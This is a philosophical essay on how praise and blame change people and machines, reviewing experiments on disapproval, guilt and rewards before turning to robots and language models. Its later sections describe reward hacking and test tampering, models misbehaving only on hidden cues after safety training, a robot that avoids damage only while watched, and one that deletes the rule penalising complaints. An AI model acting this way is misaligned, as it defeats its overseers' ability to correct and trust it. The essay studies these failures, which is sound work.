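To measure the effect of disapproval alone, experimenters have to remove the sanctions that usually come with it. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) did this in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, using a game played by groups of four students in the United States and France. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and chose how much to put in a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. A player therefore lost 0.6 units for each unit contributed, but if everyone contributed everything, each player finished the round with 32 units instead of 20.

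The students played ten rounds of this game. For the next ten rounds, they could see what the others had contributed and give each of them up to ten points. In some groups, each point was a fine that cost the sender money and took 10 per cent of the recipient's earnings. In others, the points expressed disapproval and did not affect anyone's earnings. The last ten rounds were like the first ten.

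Average contributions rose from 6.0 to 11.1 units in the groups with fines, and from 6.6 to 9.0 in the groups where players could only express disapproval. Fines and disapproval worked about equally well for the first five rounds. By the end, fines had the larger effect, but they were also expensive for everyone, so players in both conditions earned similar amounts.

Players who received even one point tended to contribute more in the next round if the point carried a fine. When points expressed only disapproval, contributions tended to rise only if a player received more than 15, which no single member of the group could give. Masclet and colleagues suggest that disapproval may change what a person does only when he sees that several people share it. Players who were fined despite contributing more than average tended to contribute less afterwards. Undeserved blame may therefore make behaviour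 worse, although undeserved disapproval without a fine had no such effect in this game.

Disapproval also worked better among people who would meet again. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, average contributions during the disapproval rounds were only 5.0 units. This suggests that disapproval works partly as a warning, since a player who receives many points can expect the others to stop contributing. The effect did not last, as all 23 of the groups that stayed together contributed less once players could no longer give points.

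The game is very different from ordinary life. The study had few groups, and the instructions told players explicitly that the points meant disapproval. The study also could not establish with certainty that the points themselves caused individual players to contribute more.

Financial incentives and disapproval can also interfere with each other. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier ran a similar experiment in which players could punish one another, and added a payment for contributing. With the payment, players punished low contributors less harshly, and average contributions were no higher. A manager who introduces a bonus for helping colleagues may find that people stop complaining about those who don't help.

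### Guilt, shame and making amends

Someone who accepts a complaint usually feels bad about what he did. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which is distress about an act, from shame, which is distress about oneself as a person. They have found that guilt tends to make people want to repair the damage, whereas shame tends to make them want to hide.

Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, asked 476 inmates of an American jail how they would react to various situations, and interviewed 332 of them a year after release. More guilt-prone inmates were less likely to have reoffended. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending, apparently because it had two opposing effects. Shame-prone inmates were more likely to blame other people or circumstances for what they had done, and those who did so reoffended more. Among inmates who did not shift the blame, shame seemed to discourage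 reoffending.

The study measured inmates' temperament, not the effect of blaming them. It also wasn't an experiment, and people who are prone to guilt may differ in other ways that keep them out of trouble. A third of the original sample missed the later interview. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that a complaint should be about the act rather than the person. A nurse who hears "You left me waiting for an hour" has something to put right, but calling her "a selfish person" gives her a reason to defend herself by blaming something else, such as the bus.

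Restorative conferences are probably the nearest thing to a direct test of complaints that give reasons. An offender meets the victim, usually with relatives or friends of both and a trained facilitator. They discuss what happened and who was hurt, and try to agree on what the offender should do about it. *Restorative Justice Conferencing Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) combined ten randomised trials with a total of 1,879 offenders. Over the following two years, offenders assigned to a conference committed fewer offences on average than those assigned to ordinary procedures alone, though the difference was modest, at about 0.15 of a standard deviation.

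Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the jail study. Its main weakness is that offenders and victims had agreed to take part before the researchers assigned them, so the result may not apply to an offender who refuses to meet anyone. Several of the reviewers had also run some of the trials. A conference also does many things at once, so an offender may change because he understands how the burglary affected his elderly victim's sleep, or because facing the victim was one of the worst hours of his life.

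### Rewards and praise

Rewards can backfire much as fines do. *Infans economicus*, in *Behavioral Scientist*, describes an experiment with children under two, who eagerly helped an adult to reach an object when they got nothing for it. After the experimenters gave them a toy for helping, they helped 40 per cent less. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, found the same pattern across 128 experiments. People who had expected a prize or payment for doing something interesting were less inclined to keep doing it once the rewards stopped.

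Praise did better than prizes in this review. It made college students more inclined to continue the activity but had no reliable effect on children. Most of the experiments were short and used puzzles or games, and Judy Cameron and other psychologists have disputed how widely the results apply. Still, the results give some reason to think that praise works best when people learn from it how they are doing, and less well when they take it as a reward.

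A set of six experiments, the first with 128 children, suggests that what people are praised for matters too. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave puzzles to American children aged about ten or eleven, told them they had done well, and then praised some for being clever and others for working hard. After failing at a harder set, the children praised for cleverness did worse on a third set than they had on the first, while those praised for effort improved.

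The finding has not held up well. In *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at it, and that's how we get hard grades*, Li and Bates (2019) repeated the procedure in three studies with 624 children aged ten to twelve in China. Praise for intelligence did not harm the children's performance. Differences between the countries could be part of the explanation, but the original effect was supposed to be large and general, and parents probably need not worry much about occasionally praising a child's intelligence. Neither paper tested moral praise. A child who hears that she was kind to share her lunch may respond quite differently from one who hears that she is good at puzzles.

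### Responsibility without blame

The philosopher Hanna Pickard thinks that blame often does harm where people most need to change. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017), she draws on her clinical work with people whose behaviour hurts themselves and others. She argues that people with addictions are not helpless, since many of them cut down or stop when they have good enough reasons, and that treating them as incapable of choice gives them no reason to try. She therefore thinks clinicians should hold patients responsible without blaming them, by asking them to explain what they did and agreeing together on what will happen if they do it again.

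Pickard thinks clinicians should avoid the hostility that usually accompanies this. Contempt and anger can make patients more ashamed and isolated, which gives those who use drugs to escape such feelings another reason to use them. She thinks staff can learn to respond with compassion instead, partly by finding out about the patient's past.

Pickard argues mainly from clinical practice, so Gogoshin's claim that she has shown empirically that this approach rehabilitates people better than blame does seems too strong. A trial that assigned half the patients to contemptuous staff would be unethical. Pickard's account of why blame fails is still plausible, and it agrees with what the jail study found about people who respond to shame by blaming others.

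Gogoshin also reports two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who wants to abandon blame altogether. When Toyota dismissed assembly workers for their mistakes, workers hid the mistakes or blamed one another, and the cars came off the line with multiple defects. The company later began to treat reporting a problem as useful, and became known for the quality of its cars. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. Neither example has a comparison group, and other things will have changed at the same time. But they illustrate a drawback of sanctions that does not appear in the crime studies. People who expect punishment for an error have a reason to conceal it, and then nobody can fix its cause.

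How much Pickard disagrees with the defenders of blame depends on what counts as blame. She argues against hostile blame, so a forward-looking theorist can accept her argument and still recommend a calmer kind. For example, a clinician might tell a patient that he broke an agreement and must now leave the group for a week. This is blame in Altehenger and Menges's broad sense, because the clinician is reacting to something that is bad according to a norm.

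### What to expect from a complaint

The nurse's colleague could draw some practical advice from this evidence, though most of it comes from settings unlike a hospital ward. He should not propose a small fine. His complaint will probably work better if others on the ward share it and she has to keep working with them. He should tell her how her lateness affects him and let her make up for it, perhaps by covering the end of one of his shifts. If she has been late because she is ill or drinking, anger is likely to make things worse, but he can still insist that the arrangement change.

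He should be less confident that she will come to care about his evenings. The researchers counted arrests, late pick-ups and contributions to a pot, and none of these measures shows whether a person has become more considerate or has just learned to avoid trouble. Gogoshin argues that blame may often teach people to avoid trouble, because it gives them a selfish reason to do what they should do anyway. She adds that McGeer and Vargas have to imagine an ideal exchange, in which the right person makes a fair complaint in the right way to a willing listener, and that few real exchanges are like this.

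Restorative conferences come closest to that ideal, and they reduce reoffending a little. But the evidence still supports Smart's version of the forward-looking view better than Vargas's. There is good reason to think that some kinds of blame influence what people do, particularly while others are watching, but much less evidence that blame makes people more responsive to moral reasons.

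## How does feedback change what a robot does?

The nurse's colleague can only guess how his complaint will affect her, but the people who build a robot have to decide how praise and blame will affect it. Søvik suggests four rules for this. The robot does what feels good and avoids what feels bad. Praise from humans feels good to it, and blame feels bad. The feeling is stronger if more people praise or blame the robot, or if they do so more strongly or for longer.

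Søvik assumes that the robot has no feelings and uses "feels" to refer to the physical state that drives its choice. He thinks that people's actions are also caused by the physical states underlying pleasure and pain, rather than by the experiences that accompany them. If so, a robot needs only a state that affects its choices in the same way, such as a stored number that rises after praise and falls after blame.

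In support, Søvik cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues, in which people drew cards from two decks and had to work out which deck was right. They began to sweat when about to draw from the wrong deck, several minutes before they consciously understood the system. This suggests that people can learn from feedback before they are aware of what they have learned. Experience may still contribute to the learning, since these people were conscious throughout. But Søvik's proposal for robots can work even if he is wrong about people.

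The rules are only a sketch, and Søvik says they would need more detail about what to do in conflicts and whose praise should count. A robot that gave everyone's praise equal weight might learn to leave parcels with thieves who thanked it. For feedback to work, a robot must also be able to compare the results of different actions and adjust its later choices. Complaining to a car that brakes whenever the car in front brakes is useless, because the car is following a fixed rule. Søvik mentions robots that already respond to feedback in a limited way, either from a trainer who says "positive" or "negative" or from people's facial expressions.

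### A robot and a flower bed

Engineers usually give such a robot a reward signal, a number that measures how good an outcome was. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a front door by a path or by a short cut across a flower bed. It assigns the short cut a value of 5 and the path a value of 4, because the short cut saves time, so it crosses the flower bed. The owner sees it and complains. The engineers have programmed a complaint to subtract 3 from the reward, so the reward for this trip is only 2.

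One trip may be unusual, so the robot doesn't replace the 5 with a 2. It moves part of the way, and a number called the learning rate determines how far:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

If the learning rate is 0.5, the shortcut is now worth 5 + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 3.5. The path is still worth 4, so the robot takes it next time. One complaint has changed what the robot does, and the robot did not have to feel anything or know why people care about flowers.

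The change may not last, because designers often make learning robots occasionally try options with lower values. Otherwise, the robot would never try the short cut again, even if the complaint had come from a visitor in a bad mood. If it tries the short cut on a day when nobody complains, the short cut's value rises from 3.5 to 4.25, halfway to 5, and the robot goes back to crossing the flowers. The students in Masclet's experiment also contributed less once the others could no longer express disapproval.

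In the long run, whether the robot keeps using the short cut depends on how often people complain. If they complain about each crossing with probability *p*, the short cut is worth 5 − 3*p* on average, which is less than 4 only if *p* is greater than one third. If the owner complains about one crossing in four, the short cut is worth 4.25 on average, and a robot that averages over many trips will keep using it.

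The engineers could also increase the penalty for each complaint. If it were 6 instead of 3, complaints would deter the robot whenever *p* was greater than one sixth. Certainty and severity are interchangeable for this robot, because only the average penalty affects what it does. Nagin argues that certainty deters people more than severity does. This may be partly because people often don't know the penalty, whereas the robot receives the exact figure with every complaint.

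Suppose the owner is at home half the time and complains about every crossing she sees. A robot that can't tell whether she is at home will learn an average value of 3.5 for the short cut and keep to the path. But if it has a camera that shows whether her car is in the drive, it can learn that the short cut is worth 2 when the car is there and 5 when it isn't. It will then keep to the path when she is at home and cross the flowers when she is out. The camera makes her complaints less effective, and harsher ones would not help, because the robot never receives a complaint while she is away.

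The robot has learned, correctly, that it loses reward for crossing the flowers only when the car is there. It could learn this without trying to deceive anyone. The owner could do better by looking for wheel marks every evening and complaining about any she found, as long as the robot could connect her complaint with the right trip. Or the engineers could penalize the robot for crushed flowers instead of for complaints. Either way, the robot would lose reward for the damage whether or not anyone saw it happen.

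People, too, may learn from blame only how to avoid trouble. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) describes a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it, which is unpleasant for the man, but his promise gave him a reason to help whether or not the friend found out. Gogoshin concludes that people who blame one another are in this respect "programming one another".

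She accepts that blame can also teach children norms, but she assumes that adult wrongdoers usually know them already. She seems to underestimate how much adults can learn from a complaint. The man may have known that he should keep promises without realising that his friend had nobody else to help him, and he may learn this from his friend's anger.

### Complaints as messages

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards and punishments as incentives or as messages. In their example, a woman wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house without going into the flower beds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was right, he will end up in the house. If he just wants biscuits, he should walk up and down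 the path all day, because every time he goes back he can earn more by coming forward again.

Scolding Fido for stepping back may not be enough to stop him from going back and forth for biscuits. If a biscuit is worth 1 and a scolding is worth -0.5, he gains 0.5 each time he steps back and then forward, and he can do this indefinitely. Going into the house would get him one last biscuit and no more after that. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of biscuits as incentives would get rid of it, either by rewarding Fido only when he reached the house or by punishing him more for going back.

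In the first experiment, online participants trained virtual dogs on a small grid containing a path, a garden and a house. They saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 people in the analysis, 36 gave feedback containing at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people and found the same pattern whether the scale offered only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

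People might correct this mistake once they saw a dog exploiting it. Three more experiments, each with 180 people, tested this by using programs that learned from feedback to control the dogs or children on the screen. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to finish the task. The reward-maximising programs tended to walk up and down collecting rewards, and participants did not respond by giving them fewer.

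People were generally worse at teaching programs that were better at maximising reward. Programs that planned ahead using a map of the grid were harder to teach than programs that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud across a white carpet.

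The researchers designed the task so that feedback would lead to different behaviour depending on whether the learner treated it as an incentive or a message. Often the behaviour would be the same. If a teacher only wants a dog to press a lever once, for example, a reward will work either way. The participants also did not think they were teaching robots, and might have taught a robot differently. But Ho and colleagues report that even people who understand this kind of learning commonly make the same mistake when they train machines.

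People seem to think of punishment as a message when they judge its effects, too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless punishments that convey a message to be as effective as harmful ones. These expectations may differ from what works, but they fit the evidence that disapproval without a fine can make players more generous.

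These findings raise a problem for Søvik's four rules. A robot that treats praise as a good to collect is the kind of learner that people in these experiments taught badly. If people thank it for every parcel it picks up from the floor, it may learn to drop more parcels so that it gets thanked more often.

Designers could instead build a robot that uses complaints as evidence. Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to the owner wanting it to keep off the flowers and to her just wanting quick deliveries. It estimates that she would complain about a crossing 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent of the time in the second. After one complaint, it should assign a 90 per cent probability to her wanting it off the flowers. This calculation does not depend on any penalty for receiving a complaint.

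Such a robot could also behave well when its owner is out. If it knows she is out, it should expect silence whatever she wants, so her silence is no reason to change its estimate of her wishes. It will keep off the flowers while she is away, provided its goal is to do what she wants and not merely to avoid her complaints.

This is closer to how Vargas and McGeer think blame should work, since the complaint gives the robot information it can use to choose what to do. But knowing what someone wants is different from knowing what is right, and if a robot simply did what its teacher wanted, a burglar could teach it to steal.

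### Training and instructions

Many current AI systems are built around a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. Its behaviour depends on that text and on the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and feedback can change either.

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that it was rude. It will probably apologise and be more polite for the rest of the conversation, because her complaint is now part of the text it is working from. The next customer starts a new conversation and may find it as rude as before. Some systems have a memory, which stores notes and adds them to later conversations. A note such as "be polite to this customer" can keep the chatbot polite to her for longer, but the effect ends if someone deletes the note. None of this changes the chatbot's parameters.

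The company can also use the complaint to train the model, which adjusts its parameters. The chatbot may then become more polite to everyone, even when its input contains no complaint or note. The delivery robot's change from 5 to 3.5 was a very simple kind of training. A customer who scolds a chatbot may therefore achieve much less than she thinks, unless the company passes her complaint on to the people who train the chatbot.

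In Søvik's account, people respond to blame through something like both memory and training. They remember praise and blame, and these memories influence them when they later face a similar choice. Over time, their experiences also change what they want to do. A man who has often regretted eating too many sweets may come to find them less tempting. A language model can change in the first way without changing in the second, as when a stored note affects its behaviour but its parameters stay the same.

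Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared changing the instructions during training with adding an instruction afterwards. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on programming problems, each with a test and an answer written to pass that test without solving the problem in general. A model trained on such answers learns to cheat in this way. One remedy is to tell it after training to write a general solution.

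The researchers also tried leaving the cheating answers in the training data and adding an instruction to produce them, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the test provided. When they later gave the model ordinary requests, it cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the instruction. All four versions of this instruction worked better than telling the model after training to write general solutions.

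They suggest that the model learns to cheat on request instead of learning to cheat in general. The delivery robot may help explain this, because its values change only when an outcome differs from what it expected. If an instruction already makes cheating likely, training has less to change in the model. Instructions that made an untrained model misbehave more also tended to work better during training, which supports this idea. But the method was fragile. In an experiment on flattery, it worked much less well when the instruction told the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if the user's solution was correct.

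### Learning the wrong lesson

A learner may draw a broader lesson from feedback than its teacher intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

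That model learned by imitating examples, but rewards can have a similar effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes tests may tamper with the tests. The study used the kind of training that Anthropic uses for its products. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, in this study, models that learned to hack rewards also began to misbehave seriously in other ways. When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to do it but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

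The models hacked rewards in both cases, but what else they learned depended on how the instructions described the hacking. Similarly, a child who wins at cards by bluffing learns something about the game, while one who gets sweets by lying to her grandmother may learn that lying is a good way to get things. Anyone who rewards or punishes a learner therefore has to consider what the learner will think the reward or punishment is for.

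However, Dubiński and colleagues found that reassuring test results can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when they said they were bored on a road trip.

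The model had learned to misbehave in a particular kind of situation, so a tester who never mentioned fish or the sea would have thought it was safe. It resembles the robot that keeps off the flowers only when the owner's car is in the drive, although the model's cue had nothing to do with whether anyone was watching.

Further training on good examples did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved when a question contained programming cues, such as a request to format the answer as code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found something similar in a model trained further using human feedback. Such training is one of the closest things language models have to praise and blame, and here it left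 some of the bad behaviour in place.

Asking for the bad behaviour during training had the same weakness. It prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but instructions resembling the one used in training could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. A separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, reports that models trained on insecure code in this way behaved well by default but misbehaved when told "You are evil". Telling them that they wrote secure code could also make them misbehave. The models had evidently learned the bad behaviour, although they rarely showed it.

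Dubiński and colleagues found less of this, but still some, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Their experiments, which they describe as small and artificial, used examples instead of rewards. More recently, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) described attempts to confine bad behaviour to requests containing an invented word. The behaviour also appeared without the word, and replacing the word with ordinary English synonyms often produced it too. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

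These studies suggest that feedback can strongly influence what a model does, but that its trainers cannot be sure what it has learned. A delivery robot that stops crossing one flower bed after a complaint might have learned to avoid all flower beds, or that one house, or anything red. Its owners would have to test it in other gardens to find out. People can also misunderstand a complaint, but someone who is unsure what she did wrong can usually ask, and the person complaining can often tell from what she says whether she has understood.

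### A robot that could rewrite its own rules

Søvik considers whether feedback might fail more radically with a very intelligent machine, which might be able to change any of its own rules and so become something completely different in a moment. People build up a fairly stable character over many years, and they cannot simply choose what feels good or bad to them. If a robot can delete the rule that makes blame feel bad, there seems to be little reason to blame it.

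In reply, Søvik asks readers to imagine that they could choose what motivates them. Their reason for making any change would have to come from something that already motivates them. A woman whose overriding aim is to do what feels good has no reason to replace that aim with always turning left. Similarly, a robot with an overriding goal would have no motive to change it. He accepts that an accident could still give a machine bad motives, much as a mutation might affect a person.

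This is a good reason to think that a robot would not change its overriding goal on a whim. But in Søvik's own scheme, the overriding goal is to do what feels good, and the rule about blame only determines what feels bad. A woman who could choose what feels bad might well decide to stop minding criticism, because that would make her life more pleasant and so serve her overriding goal.

The same can happen with the delivery robot. Suppose the owner complains about every crossing. While the robot has a rule that lowers its reward for each complaint, it takes the path and receives a reward of 4 per trip. Without this rule, it would take the short cut and receive 5. A robot whose goal was to receive the highest possible reward would therefore delete the rule.

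A robot that judged the change by its present values would instead keep the rule. It would foresee that, without the rule, it would cross the flowers and get a complaint every time. By its present values, such trips are worth only 2, less than the 4 it gets from taking the path. Søvik's reply works for this robot because the robot counts the complaints themselves as bad and does not merely want a high score. He would need to add this to his four rules.

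The objection also applies only to robots that can edit their own rules, and engineers don't have to give a delivery robot that ability. People have this ability to a small degree. A man who dislikes feeling guilty can drink, or stop seeing the friends who criticise him. This may make him harder to influence, but his friends don't usually conclude that holding him responsible was pointless.

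## What does a robot lack, as a target of blame, if it is not conscious?

When the delivery robot stopped crossing the flower bed after the owner's complaint, a number had gone down, but the robot had felt no pain. Many people would say that something was missing, even though the complaint worked. Søvik partly agrees. He thinks that choices are physical processes that can happen without experience, but he gives consciousness three other roles in holding people responsible. It makes a person a unified subject, makes her thoughts be about something, and makes blame feel bad and praise feel good.

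### A subject, thoughts and feelings

Søvik thinks a non-conscious machine is only a collection of parts, with no "I" among them to be free or responsible. By contrast, a woman who breaks her neighbour's vase, hears him complain and feels sorry has all these experiences as one person. Søvik borrows Damasio's distinction between the core self, which is the experience of being a subject from one moment to the next, and the autobiographical self, which is the store of memories that gives someone an identity over the years. A non-conscious robot would have no core self, but it could have something like an autobiographical self, since some robots already keep a record of important experiences that affects the options they consider later.

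If the point of a complaint is to influence later conduct, such a record seems to be enough. The owner's complaint on Monday has to reach whatever chooses the route on Tuesday, but nobody has to experience both days. Companies give this view some support, though less than they seem to. People hold them responsible, and a company can change its policy after a fine without having any experiences of its own. But as Semler points out, a company has conscious members, so someone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness can say that the members supply it.

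People who believe in basic desert have more reason to hold that blame and praise require a subject. They think *someone* deserves the blame or praise, and it is hard to see how a mere collection of parts could deserve anything.

Søvik also asks how electrical signals, which both robots and brains run on, could be about anything. He thinks consciousness explains why people's thoughts are about the world. Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, but holding it need not feel like anything to her. Søvik could answer that her belief is about Switzerland only because she is conscious and could bring it to mind. The example can't rule this out, since Kaitlyn is conscious.

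The same question arises about the delivery robot's map, even though the robot is not conscious. If a gardener digs up the flower bed and the robot keeps steering around a patch of bare lawn, we would naturally say that its map is wrong about the garden. This may not be aboutness in Søvik's full sense. But to work, a complaint about flowers has to change how the robot behaves around them, and a map that can be right or wrong about where the flowers are seems sufficient for that.

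Feelings are the hardest of the three to replace. Søvik asks whether a robot can know what it is doing if it does not know what anything feels like. He thinks some acts, such as wanting to cause another person pain, consist partly of experience. A stored number can replace the pain of being blamed if the aim is to change behaviour, but not if the aim is to make the wrongdoer suffer because the victim suffered. Søvik recognises that people often want this, though he denies that wrongdoers deserve it just for having done wrong. Many people also want the wrongdoer to feel guilty, which a stored number does not achieve either.

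### The argument that feelings do no work

The flower bed example shows that feedback can change a robot that feels nothing. But Søvik also wants to show that holding someone responsible can work the same way on humans and machines. To do that, he has to argue that the unpleasant feeling of being blamed is not what changes people.

His main argument uses a principle called causal closure, which holds that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause if it has a cause at all. Suppose the nurse who is often late hears her colleague's complaint, feels ashamed and sets her alarm half an hour earlier. The movement of her hand is a physical event, so according to the principle, if it has a cause, physical events, presumably in her brain and muscles, were enough to produce it. Søvik thinks her feeling of shame is not physical. It therefore seems that the shame played no part in causing the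 movement, and that her hand would have moved in the same way without it.

Søvik accepts that nobody has proved the principle, but he thinks there is a great deal of evidence for it. He also finds it hard to see how something non-physical could move anything in the brain without violating conservation of energy. He adds that electrically stimulating certain parts of the brain can give people extremely strong desires, for food or sex, and make them act accordingly. This is good evidence that desires depend on the brain, but it doesn't show that the feelings have no effect on behaviour. The current may well produce a feeling of hunger that then helps make the person eat.

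If consciousness does nothing, it is strange that evolution produced it. Søvik replies that evolution also produced the red colour of blood, which is a by-product with no effect. The comparison explains how a useless feature could exist, but not why feelings suit their circumstances so well. Burns hurt, for example, and food is pleasant when we are hungry. If feelings had no effects, burns could just as well have felt pleasant, as long as people still pulled their hands away.

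Søvik says he has argued elsewhere that consciousness influenced how brains evolved, even though it does not cause particular choices. That might explain the fit. But natural selection works through what animals do, so it is hard to see how consciousness could have affected which brains survived without affecting the animals' behavior.

### Driving, blindsight and cards

Søvik also gives examples of people doing complicated things without consciousness. A driver deep in conversation can travel for miles "on automatic pilot", adjusting to the traffic without thinking about it. In another example, a woman blames her husband for leaving the toilet seat up, and he later puts it down without consciously deciding to.

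The driver might consciously see the road the whole time but pay little attention to it and remember nothing afterwards. If so, he is not an example of action without experience. Søvik admits that the husband was conscious of the blame when he received it, but suggests that people might also unconsciously register someone's annoyance from body language and adjust to it. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment in which people behaved better because of blame they had never consciously noticed.

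Blindsight is a more striking case. Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision say they see nothing in part or all of their visual field, yet they can often point to objects there when asked to guess. Søvik mentions people who find their way through a labyrinth or catch things thrown to them. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that such people have some visual experience, but it is so faint and odd that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Other researchers defend the usual interpretation, that this vision is unconscious.

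Even if that interpretation is right, blindsight offers limited support for Søvik. Patients usually have to be prompted to guess, and a thirsty patient would not normally reach unprompted for a glass of water in his blind area. Someone who could use moral information only when told to guess would not be much of a moral agent. But the patient's failure to act unprompted may have nothing to do with his lack of experience. The information is also largely missing from his planning and reports, so he lacks access consciousness of it too.

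Søvik's best evidence is a card game in which players began to sweat in response to the losing decks before they understood the system. The version that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published in 1997 used four decks, two of which offered larger wins but lost money in the long run. The experimenters stopped the game from time to time to ask players broad questions about what was happening and how they felt about it. Players also began to prefer the good decks before they could say which they were.

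In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the questions had been too vague to reveal what the players knew. They repeated the game with detailed questions about each deck. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed that they knew enough about the decks to explain the choice. This removes the main reason for thinking that the players learned unconsciously first, though it does not prove that unconscious learning played no part. The original experiment therefore gives Søvik much less support than he supposes.

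All these examples also involve people who are conscious at other times. Semler distinguishes between needing consciousness to *exercise* moral agency on a particular occasion and needing it to have the *capacity* for moral agency. A pianist can play a familiar piece without thinking about her fingers, but it doesn't follow that she could have learned it without ever thinking about them. Søvik anticipates this point and agrees that it would make a difference if someone had never been conscious and so had never understood that anything was good or bad.

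### If feelings are physical

Many philosophers reject Søvik's assumption that consciousness is not physical. If the nurse's shame is a process in her brain, causal closure gives no reason to think it has no effects. It may be one of the physical causes that made her set the alarm. Søvik could then no longer say that blame would change people in the same way if they felt nothing, because removing the feeling would remove part of the cause.

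His conclusion about robots could still be right, because something else might do in a robot what shame does in the nurse, much as a dialysis machine cleans blood without containing a kidney. The delivery robot's reward signal already does a small part of what shame does. Whether a non-conscious state could do all of it depends on what shame is. On some physicalist theories, any state that did everything shame does would be shame, whatever it was made of. A robot that responded to blame exactly as people do, in its internal processes as well as its behavior, would then have to be conscious. Other physicalists think that experience depends on living tissue, in which case such a robot might still feel nothing.

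The claim that people can influence both humans and robots by praise and blame therefore does not depend on the causal argument, but the claim that the process is the same in both does. This second claim is also awkward for anyone who justifies blame by its effects. If the pain of being blamed contributes nothing to the improvement, it is a harm with no benefit, and they should want to find a way of blaming people without causing it.

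### Knowing that something is wrong

Philosophers who think moral agents must be conscious are usually more concerned with whether a robot could understand what it had done than with what caused its behaviour. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from a broad notion of agency that includes dogs, because a dog fetching a stick is performing an action and a tree growing leaves is not. But only people can deliberate about reasons. As Semler summarises it, Himma's argument against robots being moral agents is that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

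Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues for a similar conclusion by imagining zombies that behave just as people do. They give to charity, betray their friends and appear to regret it, but they feel no empathy or remorse. She thinks that such creatures could do good and harm but, like a hurricane, could not be moral agents. She says that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. A machine that feels nothing could have a list of "values" weighted by importance, but it could not value anything, and so could not act for moral reasons.

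Véliz applies this to a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The robot may do what a considerate person would do, but she denies that the woman's struggle gives it a reason to help. She also says that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. That described the systems of 2021 better than it describes current ones. If a customer explains why a chatbot's tone was upsetting, the explanation can now change the chatbot's later replies. Véliz could still say that the chatbot responds to the words and not to the reason.

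Véliz's argument about pain is more persuasive, but it proves less than she wants. A man who had never felt physical or emotional pain would surely lack something when he apologised for breaking someone's arm. But he could still know that people with broken arms scream, cannot work, and would give up a great deal to avoid the injury. He could also know that this counts against breaking arms, and refrain for that reason. Véliz would say he did not really grasp why it counts, while Semler thinks he could. They seem to disagree about how much understanding responsibility requires. Blaming him for breaking someone's arm on purpose would not seem absurd, though one might expect less from him in subtle cases, such as knowing when a joke has become cruel.

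Semler does not set a very low standard either, since she thinks a moral agent must possess moral concepts. She suggests that this may require the ability to combine concepts freely. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. By this test, a robot that slowed down outside schools but could not apply the idea of endangering children to a playground would lack that concept, even if it had learned to use the phrase "endangering children" to explain why it slowed down.

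In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy sets a different requirement from Himma and Véliz, although he sounds as if he supports them. He holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that make it right or wrong. He discusses Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to the home of his wife's parents, apparently while sleepwalking, and killed his mother-in-law. Parks steered the car successfully, so his brain was using information about the road. But on Levy's account, he was not aware of what he was doing in a way that let his values and plans influence it, so he had no chance to stop himself, even though he loved his mother-in-law.

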